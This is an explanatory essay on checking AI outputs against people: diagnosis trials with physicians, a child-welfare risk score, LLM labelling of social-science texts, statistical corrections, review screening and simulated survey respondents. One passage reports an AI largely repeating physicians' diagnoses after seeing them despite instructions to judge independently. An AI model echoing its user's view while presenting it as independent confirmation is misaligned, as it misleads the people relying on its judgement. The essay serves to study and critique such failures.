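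In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and next steps before the physicians gave theirs. In the other, the physicians answered first, using conventional resources. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. The system also offered both groups a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed or disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they saw it after answering on their own. The second group's initial answers scored 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence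 interval 1.1 to 16).

This result is limited evidence against judging first, because the researchers had planted no errors. The AI was usually right and scored 12 points higher than the physicians did without it, so they could score well by staying close to its answer. That habit would be harmful when the AI is wrong. To find out which order is safer, researchers would have to repeat the trial with flawed suggestions like those in Qazi's first trial.

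When physicians judge a case before consulting the AI, they leave a record of what they would have done alone. From such records, Everett and colleagues found that after physicians consulted the AI, their decisions improved in 52 cases, got worse in 12 and scored the same in 83. A hospital that kept these records could look for patterns in the cases where decisions got worse. The 52 improvements may not all be due to the AI, since the physicians also had a second chance to think about each case.

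The order affected the AI's answers too. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group. When the AI answered first, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases. When it had already been given the physician's answers, this rose to 48%, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A physician might take such agreement as confirmation when the AI had partly repeated her own opinion. If a hospital wants two independent judgements, it has to keep the physician and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both are complete.

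Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for the improvement, because Goh and colleagues found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot on the same cases. But the doctors in the two trials also differed in their experience with AI. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to the two kinds of chatbot would be a fairer test.

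### Hotline staff who overruled wrong risk scores

The most encouraging evidence on human review comes from social services and predates chatbots. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using administrative records. The program also flagged cases with a high predicted risk that the child would be removed from home, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case without investigating.

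The county later discovered that a technical fault had been giving the program some wrong information, often a zero where the records showed a history with public services. As a result, staff had seen false scores about real children, which researchers could never have shown them deliberately. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the staff did.

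The staff took the program into account. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45% of all calls, but the share they investigated among cases that deserved a flag rose from 58% to 71%. But they did not follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. How low the displayed score was made little difference to whether staff investigated a case that deserved a flag.

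The results of the investigations support their judgement. A social worker visits each investigated family and decides whether it needs services. Among investigated families in the same band of scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those the program had flagged by mistake. Outside the highest band, they showed little sign of noticing overestimates. Some of these families may have needed an investigation for other reasons, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. "Right" here only means the score the program would have given with accurate data. The program could have been wrong about a child even then, and the study can't show whether staff would have noticed.

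### What reviewers need

De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions, so they could not vary working conditions one at a time to see which mattered. After talking to the county's staff, they offered several explanations, which also help make sense of the trials with doctors and patients.

Hotline staff had information that the program lacked. They had heard the call and could open the original records to see the history that the program had counted as zero. In Everett and colleagues' trial, one physician could tell that the AI was wrong to say a patient had a fever, because the case gave the temperature as 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold. The patients in Bean and colleagues' study knew their symptoms but had no way to check a diagnosis. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of a case is in a similar position, because the summary will lack any fact that the AI left out or misread.

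The program also gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but staff might equally have trusted the list and stopped looking at the records. Chatbots make the second possibility more likely because they give fluent reasons with almost every answer.

Checking the records takes time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found people over-relied on automated advice more when they were under time pressure or had complex tasks. But time alone isn't enough, since the doctors in Qazi's first trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still did much worse with the flawed suggestions.

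Finally, staff had the authority to disagree. They closed about a third of flagged cases even when doing so required a supervisor's approval. The extra step probably discouraged some justified closures, but it didn't make the recommendation binding. By contrast, an insurance company's doctor who has to sign off hundreds of refusals in a day is formally allowed to overrule any of them but doesn't have time to do so.

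These conditions may not last. The hotline staff had learned to read the records before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Everett and colleagues list the same worry, which they call deskilling, among the risks of AI in medicine. Doctors who rely on a tool may lose the ability to work without it and to notice when it is wrong, and new doctors who use AI from their first day may never acquire that ability. The county could look for early signs by comparing how often staff hired before and after August 2016 corrected the faulty scores, although the newer staff would also have had less experience.

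## How do social researchers check AI-coded data against human coders?

Social researchers have people check a sample of the AI's labels and use the result to decide how far to trust the rest. If a political scientist has a language model label 20,000 posts, reading them all would defeat the purpose of using the model. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, could look into each doubtful score before they acted on it.

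They also worry about different errors. One mislabelled post rarely matters to a study of political hostility, but errors that fall more heavily on one party than on the other distort the comparison between them. In the opening example, a model that labelled 95.5% of posts correctly produced a false difference of 540 posts in this way.

### From a definition to a labelled archive

Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, fits the model into the double-coding routine that social scientists already use. For the hostile posts, the work would go roughly like this:

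1. The researchers define hostility in a codebook before they see any of the model's labels. They decide, for example, whether swearing counts and whether an attack on a party is the same as an attack on a person.
2. Trained coders independently label a small, representative set of posts. The model labels the same posts, following a prompt based on the codebook.
3. The researchers examine the posts on which the coders disagreed with one another or with the model.
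4. They revise the codebook, the prompt or both, and repeat the exercise on new posts until agreement is good enough.
5. The coders label a fresh random sample, and the researchers compare it with the model's labels. This is the validation.
6. The model labels everything else, with the same version, prompt and settings.

The sample in step 5 has to be fresh because the researchers have adjusted the prompt to the earlier posts. If they try twenty prompts on the same hundred posts and keep the best one, part of its score will be luck.

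Step 3 can improve the definition as well as the prompt. In a project on populism, Törnberg's team found that the model's disagreements with the coders exposed assumptions the coders had never written down, because they shared a cultural background. Törnberg also warns that models give very convincing explanations, which can sway coders too much. Coders should therefore record their own labels before seeing the model's labels or explanations.

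The model in step 6 must be the one the researchers tested. Companies sometimes change a commercial model without notice or withdraw an old version. Törnberg prefers open models that researchers can keep on their own computers, although a difficult task may need a more capable commercial one.

The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, so a percentage is a poor guide to how many posts coders should label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts should usually code 5% to 10% of the texts. At 5%, they would code 3,400 posts from a set of 68,000, which is plenty for most purposes, but only 30 from a set of 600.

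### Why agreement with coders is not enough

Agreement with human coders is only one kind of evidence for construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. If a codebook for hostility tells coders to look for insults and swear words, the coders and the model might agree on every post and still miss a politely worded threat. Their labels would be reliable, but they would measure rudeness rather than hostility.

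Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) list six kinds in *Validating LLMs in social science*. The checks in the last column apply their questions to the hostile posts.

| Kind of validity | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | Read 100 labelled posts and see whether the overall share of hostile ones is believable |
| Convergent | Do the labels match an accepted measurement of the same concept? | Compare them with coders' labels on a random sample |
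| Content | Do the labels cover every part of the concept? | Test the model separately on insults, threats and calls for violence |
| Discriminant | Do the labels capture a related but different concept? | Test the model on posts that are angry about taxes but attack nobody |
| Predictive | Are the labels related to outside facts as they should be? | See whether users report the "hostile" posts more often |
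| Hypothesis | Do the labels fit well-supported theories? | See whether hostility rises at times when earlier research says it should |

Some of these checks can mislead. If users mostly report posts by their political opponents, a biased model might match the reports better than a fair one. A hypothesis check becomes circular if researchers accept the labels because they confirm a theory and then use them as evidence for it. The discriminant check is probably the most useful for the political scientist, because testing the model on rough but friendly jokes from both parties would have revealed its mistake directly.

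### What researchers do in practice

Desai and colleagues reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. In 27 of them, researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 measurement tasks. Most involved labelling or coding data, and three used simulated respondents.

The researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for the concept in 29 tasks. One prompt asked "Is the following post offensive?" without explaining what counted as offensive. Only four tasks came with detailed rules about what to include and exclude. Without such rules, nobody can see how the model interpreted the concept. Research cited by Desai and colleagues found that putting a long definition into the prompt sometimes made the labels worse. They recommend writing the definition anyway, because people need it to judge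 whether the labels are right.

The papers reported no validation for eight tasks, five of which fed into a paper's main analysis. Another team labelled headlines for four concepts but validated only the most important one. When researchers validated their labels, they usually compared them with other measurements of the same concept. In 28 of the 42 validated tasks, they used just one of the six kinds of evidence.

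The standards for comparison were sometimes weak too. For six tasks, the researchers didn't report how well their human coders agreed. For eight, they compared the model with an off-the-shelf tool, such as a program that counts emotional words, and mostly hadn't checked whether it worked on their own texts. Many also reported simple percent agreement instead of kappa or a similar measure.

One human-coded sample contained 50 of 68,000 posts. If a model labels 45 of 50 posts correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. If 5% of the posts are hostile, a sample of 50 will contain about two or three of them, too few to estimate reliably how many hostile posts the model misses.

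Researchers can easily overlook cases that the model refuses to code. One team discarded posts that set off a company's content filter, and another repeated its question until the model gave a number. If the filter mostly blocks very hostile posts, discarding them will make the debate look less hostile than it was.

These 27 papers come from early adopters publishing in selective journals, so practice elsewhere may differ. Some researchers may have run checks they did not report. For the survey, two coders each took about half of the papers, and the main coder then reviewed the other's work. This procedure is sensible, but it doesn't measure how closely two people working independently would have agreed about what counts as validation.

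### How often do the errors change a conclusion?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how a language model's mistakes affect a study's findings. The title refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A researcher can do the same with language models by trying different models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues also use "hacking" for accidents, in which an honest researcher chooses a reasonable model and prompt but still reaches a wrong conclusion.

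One research team collected 37 labelling tasks from published research, all with human labels, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about them. Each hypothesis concerned a difference between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative Party manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. The team tested every hypothesis with the human labels, then again with labels from 18 models, using several prompts for each task. If the two tests led to different conclusions, they counted the model's conclusion as wrong.

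A model can cause four kinds of error, and the table shows how the model in the opening example could cause all of them. There are 10,000 posts from each party, and the model finds every hostile post but also flags 2% of party A's harmless posts and 8% of party B's.

| Truly hostile posts, A and B | Model's counts, A and B | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,180 and 1,720 | False positive: the model creates a difference |
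| 1,600 and 1,000 | 1,768 and 1,720 | False negative: a real difference is no longer significant |
| 1,300 and 1,000 | 1,474 and 1,720 | Wrong sign: the less hostile party looks more hostile |
| 1,000 and 1,200 | 1,180 and 1,904 | Exaggeration: a difference of 200 becomes 724 |

GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate, 31%. It found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, hardly better than the 53% error rate from random labels. Even when the models found a real difference in the right direction, their estimates of its size were too high or too low by an average of 41% to 77%, depending on the model.

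The 31% figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it would match the actual share of wrong conclusions only in a field where half of the tested hypotheses are true. It is also an average over very different tasks. Some models had an error rate of about 5% when detecting humour, but over 65% on some tasks involving political ideology or the framing of an issue.

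#### Can researchers tell when a conclusion is safe?

More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but high accuracy did not guarantee correct ones. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score of 93% still gave the wrong answer for half of the hypotheses. High agreement among the human coders did not predict a low error rate either. Baumann and colleagues also found that models which passed the alternative annotator test described earlier could still produce unreliable findings. This can happen when a model does as well as another coder overall but makes most of its mistakes on one party's posts.

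The best warning sign of an error was a result close to the usual threshold for significance, a p-value of 0.05, where error rates approached 70%. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because changing a few labels is enough to move a borderline result across the threshold. A second team of human coders might have changed some of these conclusions too.

A dishonest researcher could easily get a false positive by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. A reader who sees only the final prompt cannot tell how many others the researcher tried.

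Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their models and prompts, which means publishing their choices before seeing any results. But a researcher could secretly try many options first and then preregister the one that gave the result they wanted. To prevent this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to running the analysis on the next suitable model that a company releases, which they can't have tried. In a preregistered test, six of seven combinations that had produced false results on an earlier model no longer did so on the new one. The test was small, and the method doesn't correct errors that old and new models share.

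The study by Baumann and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may make fewer errors. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, which may not be a question anyone would study. But the study may also understate errors, because the team removed texts on which the human coders had disagreed. Real projects have to include those texts, which are probably harder for models too.

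### Correcting the totals with human labels

Instead of merely deciding whether the model is good enough, researchers can use the coders' sample to correct its results. One method is prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It produces valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the model works or how accurate it is. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies, gives the formula for an average, which in words is:

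corrected estimate = model's average on all the texts + (coders' average − model's average) on the sample

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 posts as hostile. The researchers draw a separate random sample of 500 posts, of which the model labels 31% as hostile and human coders label 25%. The model overestimates by 6 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 30 + (25 − 31) = 24%.

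The reason not to report just the coders' 25% is its standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one random sample to another. For the coders' labels alone, the standard error is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 500, or about 1.9 percentage points.

The standard error of the corrected estimate depends on how often the model and the coders disagree. Suppose the model wrongly flags 8% of the sample and misses 2%, which gives the net error of 6 points. The variance of the difference between their labels is then 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06², or 0.0964. Dividing by the 500 posts in the sample gives 0.000193. The model's average on the 10,000 posts adds another 0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000, or 0.000021. The square root of the total is about 1.5 points. Without the model, the coders would need to label about 880 posts to get the same precision, about 380 more than in the sample.

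A worse model can make the estimate less precise. If it wrongly flags 16% of the sample and misses 10%, the net error is still 6 points and the corrected estimate is still 24%. But the standard error rises to 2.3 points, so the researchers would do better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023), an improved version of the method, adjusts automatically to the quality of the model's labels to address this.

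#### Comparing groups

To compare the two parties, the researchers have to correct each party's figure separately. In the opening example, the model labels 11.8% of one party's posts hostile and 17.2% of the other's, when the true rate is 10% for both. A single correction would subtract 4.5 points from each figure and leave the false gap of 5.4 points unchanged. If the coders label 500 posts from each party and the researchers use each set to correct that party's figure, the gap will on average disappear.

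Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extends this idea to regressions and other analyses. It calculates an adjusted label for every post:

1. A statistical model predicts the coders' label from the language model's label and other known facts, such as the author's party.
2. If the coders labelled the post, the method subtracts the prediction from their label and divides the result by the post's chance of being in the sample.
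3. It adds this amount to the prediction. For a post that the coders did not label, the prediction stands.

Suppose the prediction for a post is 0.7, on a scale where 0 is harmless and 1 is hostile. The coders, who checked one post in twenty, call it harmless. The adjusted label is 0.7 + (0 − 0.7) / 0.05, or −13.3. This number makes no sense as a description of one post, but the post also represents nineteen others that nobody checked, and the average over the whole archive is correct. Egami and colleagues note that the method isn't meant for projects that need a correct label for each text, so a platform could not use it to decide which posts to remove.

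Texts can have different chances of being in the sample, as long as the researchers know each text's chance. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses the method to trace how solidarity with migrants has changed since the nineteenth century. The archive has far more material from some decades than others, so the researchers sampled each decade separately and used each decade's sampling rate in the correction.

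#### When is the correction worth it?

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method on their hypotheses. Without a correction, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference came out as significant, even when the researchers replaced some of the model's labels with human ones. The related method reduced this rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, the corrected analyses missed or reversed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points.

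The example of the two parties shows why. Without a correction, the margin of error on the gap is about 1 point either way, which is far too narrow because it ignores the model's mistakes. With 500 labelled posts per party, the corrected margin is about 2.7 points. The correction removes the false gap of 5.4 points, but the researchers would now usually fail to detect a real gap of 2 points. They could never have measured a gap that small reliably with this model and this many human labels, although the uncorrected analysis made it look possible.

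Baumann and colleagues found that using 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases, which was better on average than any method that used a model. Other evidence is more favourable to the corrections. Egami and colleagues reported low bias and nearly correct confidence intervals on 18 tasks. Ziems and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, report that even with 25 human labels per task, more than 86% of the method's intervals contained the true value. That is respectable for so few labels, though below the usual 95%. Even a valid interval can be too wide to answer the research question.

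*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) points out that there is no formula for predicting whether a correction will help more than additional expert labels. Researchers can find out by calculating both standard errors from a pilot sample, as in the example above. They should commit to the more precise method before looking at the result, since choosing whichever one gives a significant finding would be another form of hacking.

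### When the coders are wrong

All of these corrections assume that each text had a known, nonzero chance of being in the sample. A sample from last year won't correct this year's posts if people have started to write differently. The methods also treat the human coders' labels as correct.

If the human coders miss the irony in some posts and wrongly mark 3% of the sample as hostile, the corrected estimate of 24% should be 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21.1% to 26.9%, so it doesn't include the right answer. The interval accounts for random variation in which posts were sampled, but not for a mistake that the coders share. Labelling more posts would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

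Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, offer a partial remedy for projects that have some expert time available. Two ordinary coders label the whole sample, and an expert decides the correct labels for part of it. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the model's. The expert can focus on posts the coders disagreed about, but must also review a random share of those they agreed on, because two coders can make the same mistake.

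In simulations and in tests based on Wikipedia discussions, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, when the coders' labels contained useful information. The expert's decision still counts as the truth, and Chew and Williams explicitly define the correct label as the one that the chosen expert procedure would give. Whether that procedure measures hostility is again a question of construct validity, which statistics can't answer.

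Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, doubts that human labels should be the standard, because coders get tired, change their standards as they go along and bring their own opinions. She also cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks, in which case the "human" standard is partly another model's output. In her alternative, which needs no human coders, a model labels a text and then writes new texts from the label. The label passes if the new texts are close enough in meaning to the original. Two further checks test whether the model can recover a label from its own text and whether different labels lead to clearly different texts.

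This test could catch a label that has little to do with the text. Hansen acknowledges that it would miss errors in labelling and writing that cancel each other out, though she considers this very unlikely. I think the risk is greater for contested concepts. A model that mistakes rough jokes for hostility may also write rough jokes when asked for a hostile post, so its labels could pass. Passing shows that the model uses "hostile" consistently, but not that it uses the word as the codebook does, which is what the political scientist needs to know.

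### Screening studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find and combine all the research on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes or whether a school programme reduces truancy. Doctors and governments often rely on these reviews more than on single studies. Reviewers start with a broad search that may return thousands of papers, screen the titles and abstracts, and read only the promising papers in full. Screening means labelling each paper "include" or "exclude", and reviewers increasingly use AI for it.

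Excluding a relevant paper is a worse mistake than including an irrelevant one, which someone will read and throw out. Probably nobody will look at the excluded paper again, so the review's conclusion may be wrong, especially if the missing studies have something in common. For example, an AI trained on English papers might tend to exclude trials from countries where the treatment works less well.

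Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, 50 of them relevant. An AI wrongly excludes 10 of the relevant ones and wrongly includes 200 others. It agrees with the experts on 95.8% of the abstracts but finds only 80% of the relevant ones. As with the rare emergencies, the second figure is the one to look at.

A random check of the excluded abstracts may not reveal that the AI missed relevant studies. The AI has excluded 4,760 abstracts, including 10 relevant studies. A reviewer who rereads 500 of these abstracts at random has about a one in three chance of finding none of the 10. She will learn more by testing the AI on an earlier review of a similar topic, for which people have already identified the relevant studies.

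In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) cite an estimated 13% risk that a person who screens abstracts alone will wrongly exclude a relevant study. They suggest that an AI could act as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where one person often screens alone. If the AI missed 20% of relevant studies and the team kept every paper that either reviewer chose, both would miss only 2.6%, as long as their mistakes were unrelated. The real figure would probably be higher, because a vague abstract can mislead both. Replacing the person with the same AI would raise the share of relevant studies missed from 13% to 20%.

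The position statement gives the shared view of four organisations that set standards for such reviews. The best known are Cochrane, which covers healthcare, and the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy. All four endorse the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. According to slides from the National Academies in the United States, more than 30 people from organisations around the world eventually joined the RAISE team, which published a first version in September 2024 and an expanded one in 2025.

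Under the statement, authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. A person has to oversee its use, and the authors remain responsible for the result. They should plan the use of AI in the protocol, the document that sets out a review's methods in advance. In the published review, they should declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, which includes screening but generally not spelling corrections. The report should give:

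- the tool's name and version, and when the authors used it
- what they used it for
- evidence that it is sound and suitable for this particular review
- their own financial or other interests in it
- its known limitations and how these might affect the findings

The evidence can come from published evaluations, preferably by independent researchers and on similar topics. Review teams that are unsure whether those results apply may need to pilot the tool on their own material. Flemyng and colleagues also ask developers to publish their test results and describe the data behind them, because review teams otherwise have little evidence for judging a tool.

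The statement sets no minimum share of relevant studies that a tool must find. It advises authors to consider who will use the review and how much error the conclusions can tolerate. That is reasonable, because missing one small study out of fifty may change nothing, while missing one of three trials of a new drug could reverse the advice. But it allows a team to choose a lenient standard after seeing how its tool performs. Authors would do better to put a number in the protocol before they run the test, as with a non-inferiority margin.

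## Can simulated respondents and AI policy advice be checked against people and experts?

Researchers use language models to label posts and screen abstracts written by people, and some now also use them to simulate the people who answer surveys or take part in experiments. To create a simulated respondent, a researcher describes a person to the model (say, a 58-year-old Republican woman in Ohio who left school at 18), shows it a survey question or an experimental message, and asks how that person would respond. The researcher repeats this with hundreds of descriptions that together match the make-up of a population, then analyses the answers like those of an ordinary survey. A digital twin is a simulated respondent that imitates one real person, based on that person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript.

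Simulated respondents appeal to researchers mainly because they are cheaper and faster than human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) also describes the bolder hope that they might stand in for people who are hard to reach, such as political elites, small minorities or past generations. Another hope is that questionnaires could be longer, because simulated respondents don't get tired. The practice is still rare in leading journals, where Desai and colleagues found only two papers that used it.

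### The case for simulated respondents

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues asked human raters to distinguish texts written by people from texts written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Raters' failure to tell the difference is weak evidence on its own that a simulation is valid, though supporters often cite it. Every answer can sound human even when the mix of opinions is wrong. For example, a model could write 1,000 plausible answers of which 800 support a tax that only half the public supports.

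Predicting the results of real experiments is a harder test. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published by Ashokkumar and colleagues in *Nature* in July 2026, uses 70 preregistered American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The German newspaper taz, in *Der berechenbare Mensch*, reports that GPT-4 received each study's design and invented profiles listing age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and world view. The researchers compared the simulated answers between conditions, as they would with real participants. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects.

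GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Its predictions also correlated highly with the results of studies that had not been published or posted before its training data ended, so memorization can't explain that accuracy. On 15 megastudies, very large experiments that test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared how well GPT-4 and 119 experts forecast the results of one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts. It was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous model, so one model's accuracy is weak evidence of another's.

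### The case against

Simulated answers usually vary less than people's answers. Hullman and colleagues list six studies that found this, including *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* by Bisbee and colleagues (2024). Suppose a message moves opinion by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 10, the same 2 points look like an effect of 0.2, and a study would seem to need only a quarter as many respondents to detect it.

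Simulations also produce effects that people don't show. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), by Cui, Li and Zhou, reran 156 randomly selected psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. According to Hullman and colleagues, the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people were significant in the simulation, depending on the model. For topics such as race and gender, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%. Interactions, in which an effect depends on a second factor such as the participant's sex, were also harder to reproduce. *The AI interviewer* cites a reproduction rate of 47% for GPT-4.

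Digital twins should do better, because they draw on much more information about each person. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built a twin of each. The twins predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,058 people and reported a similar figure, 88%, for experiments in behavioural economics.

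These percentages are easy to misread because they are relative to how often people repeat their own answers. If someone repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks, a twin that scores 85% has matched 68% of her answers. Many survey questions have one popular answer, and a program that always chose it might match 60%, for a score of 75%, without knowing anything about her. A twin's score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a program like this. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a newer study, which found that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals behind them.

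### Why a high correlation doesn't justify replacing people

A correlation shows whether larger predictions go with larger effects, but not whether the predictions are the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. GPT-4 made this kind of error in the *Nature* study, predicting effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Human forecasters overestimate effects too, but the error still matters because a researcher who planned a study around the doubled figure would recruit about a quarter of the participants needed.

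Hullman and colleagues object more generally to a common pattern they call "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model reproduces some known human results and then use it alone on related questions. For example, a team might find that a model plays a trust game much as people do and conclude that they can use it to study human trust. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues (2025), Hullman and colleagues argue that this step requires two conditions.

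The test material must not have been in the model's training data. If that data included hundreds of papers on the trust game, the model's success at that game won't carry over to a new one. Researchers can rarely rule out this overlap, because the companies behind the largest models seldom release their training data. Researchers can instead use a model with open training data, or test a model only on studies that postdate it. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only one, the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, compared a model's predictions with human predictions on novel material.

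The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. As with the hostile posts, a model can create a false gap between two parties even if its errors cancel out overall. It might predict that one party's supporters give $52 to charity and the other's $48 when both give $50. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

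Past experiments can't establish that this second condition holds for a new one, because the errors may vary with party affiliation on one question and with age on the next. The researcher would have to ask people, and someone with enough human answers to rule out such errors has little need for the simulation.

### Pilots and conclusions

How much a simulation's errors matter depends on how the researcher uses the results. In exploratory work, a health department might try twenty vaccination messages on simulated respondents and test the best three on people. If the simulation is wrong, the department wastes a pilot, and it may discard a good message without finding out. In confirmatory work, the researcher wants to claim that a message changes people's minds, and an error ends up in the published result or in a campaign.

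Researchers need to be careful even when they use a simulation only as a pilot. If 20 of a researcher's 100 ideas would really work, then at the highest rates in the replication by Cui and colleagues, the simulation would show a significant effect for 16 of the 20 good ideas and 66 of the 80 bad ones. About 20% of the ideas that passed would really work, the same share as before the simulation. This calculation is pessimistic because the two rates may come from different models and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. But it suggests that statistical significance is a poor filter when a researcher can generate as many respondents as she likes. Ranking the ideas by predicted effect is more promising, though small effects remain difficult. In work by Manning and colleagues, simulations got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were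 among the smaller effects.

For confirmatory work, Hullman and colleagues recommend combining simulated answers with a human sample, using the same corrections as for AI-coded texts. These corrections keep the model's bias out of the estimate, but they have saved little money so far. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

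Labelling texts can bring larger gains because trained coders are fairly consistent, whereas people often answer the same survey question differently a few weeks later, and no model can predict that variation. A 13% gain may still be worthwhile in an expensive health trial. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) offer software that helps researchers divide a budget between human responses and model predictions. They call simulation without human data unreliable.

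### The supporters' reply

Supporters can answer that simulations should be compared with an expert's guess, because a perfect human study is seldom the alternative. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and governments which policies to adopt, often before anyone has tested them. GPT-4 roughly matched expert guesses in the *Nature* study. According to Bickley, combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

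The methods are also improving. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis, Liu and colleagues defend the approach but concede that the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues have since trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Their best model's predictions for completely unseen studies were 36% closer to the spread of human answers.

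The most recent evidence is from Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the effects directly, without simulating respondents. She used only papers whose results became public after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Roughly 80% of the results fell within the model's 80% intervals, so its ranges were also about right.

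Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies whose results they could have forecast so well. One gain is learning which forecasts were wrong, which nobody knows in advance. A few papers accounted for much of the models' average squared error, and a surprising result is often the best reason for having run an experiment. Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with experts forecasting the same studies, so her results don't show that the models would forecast better than a good economist.

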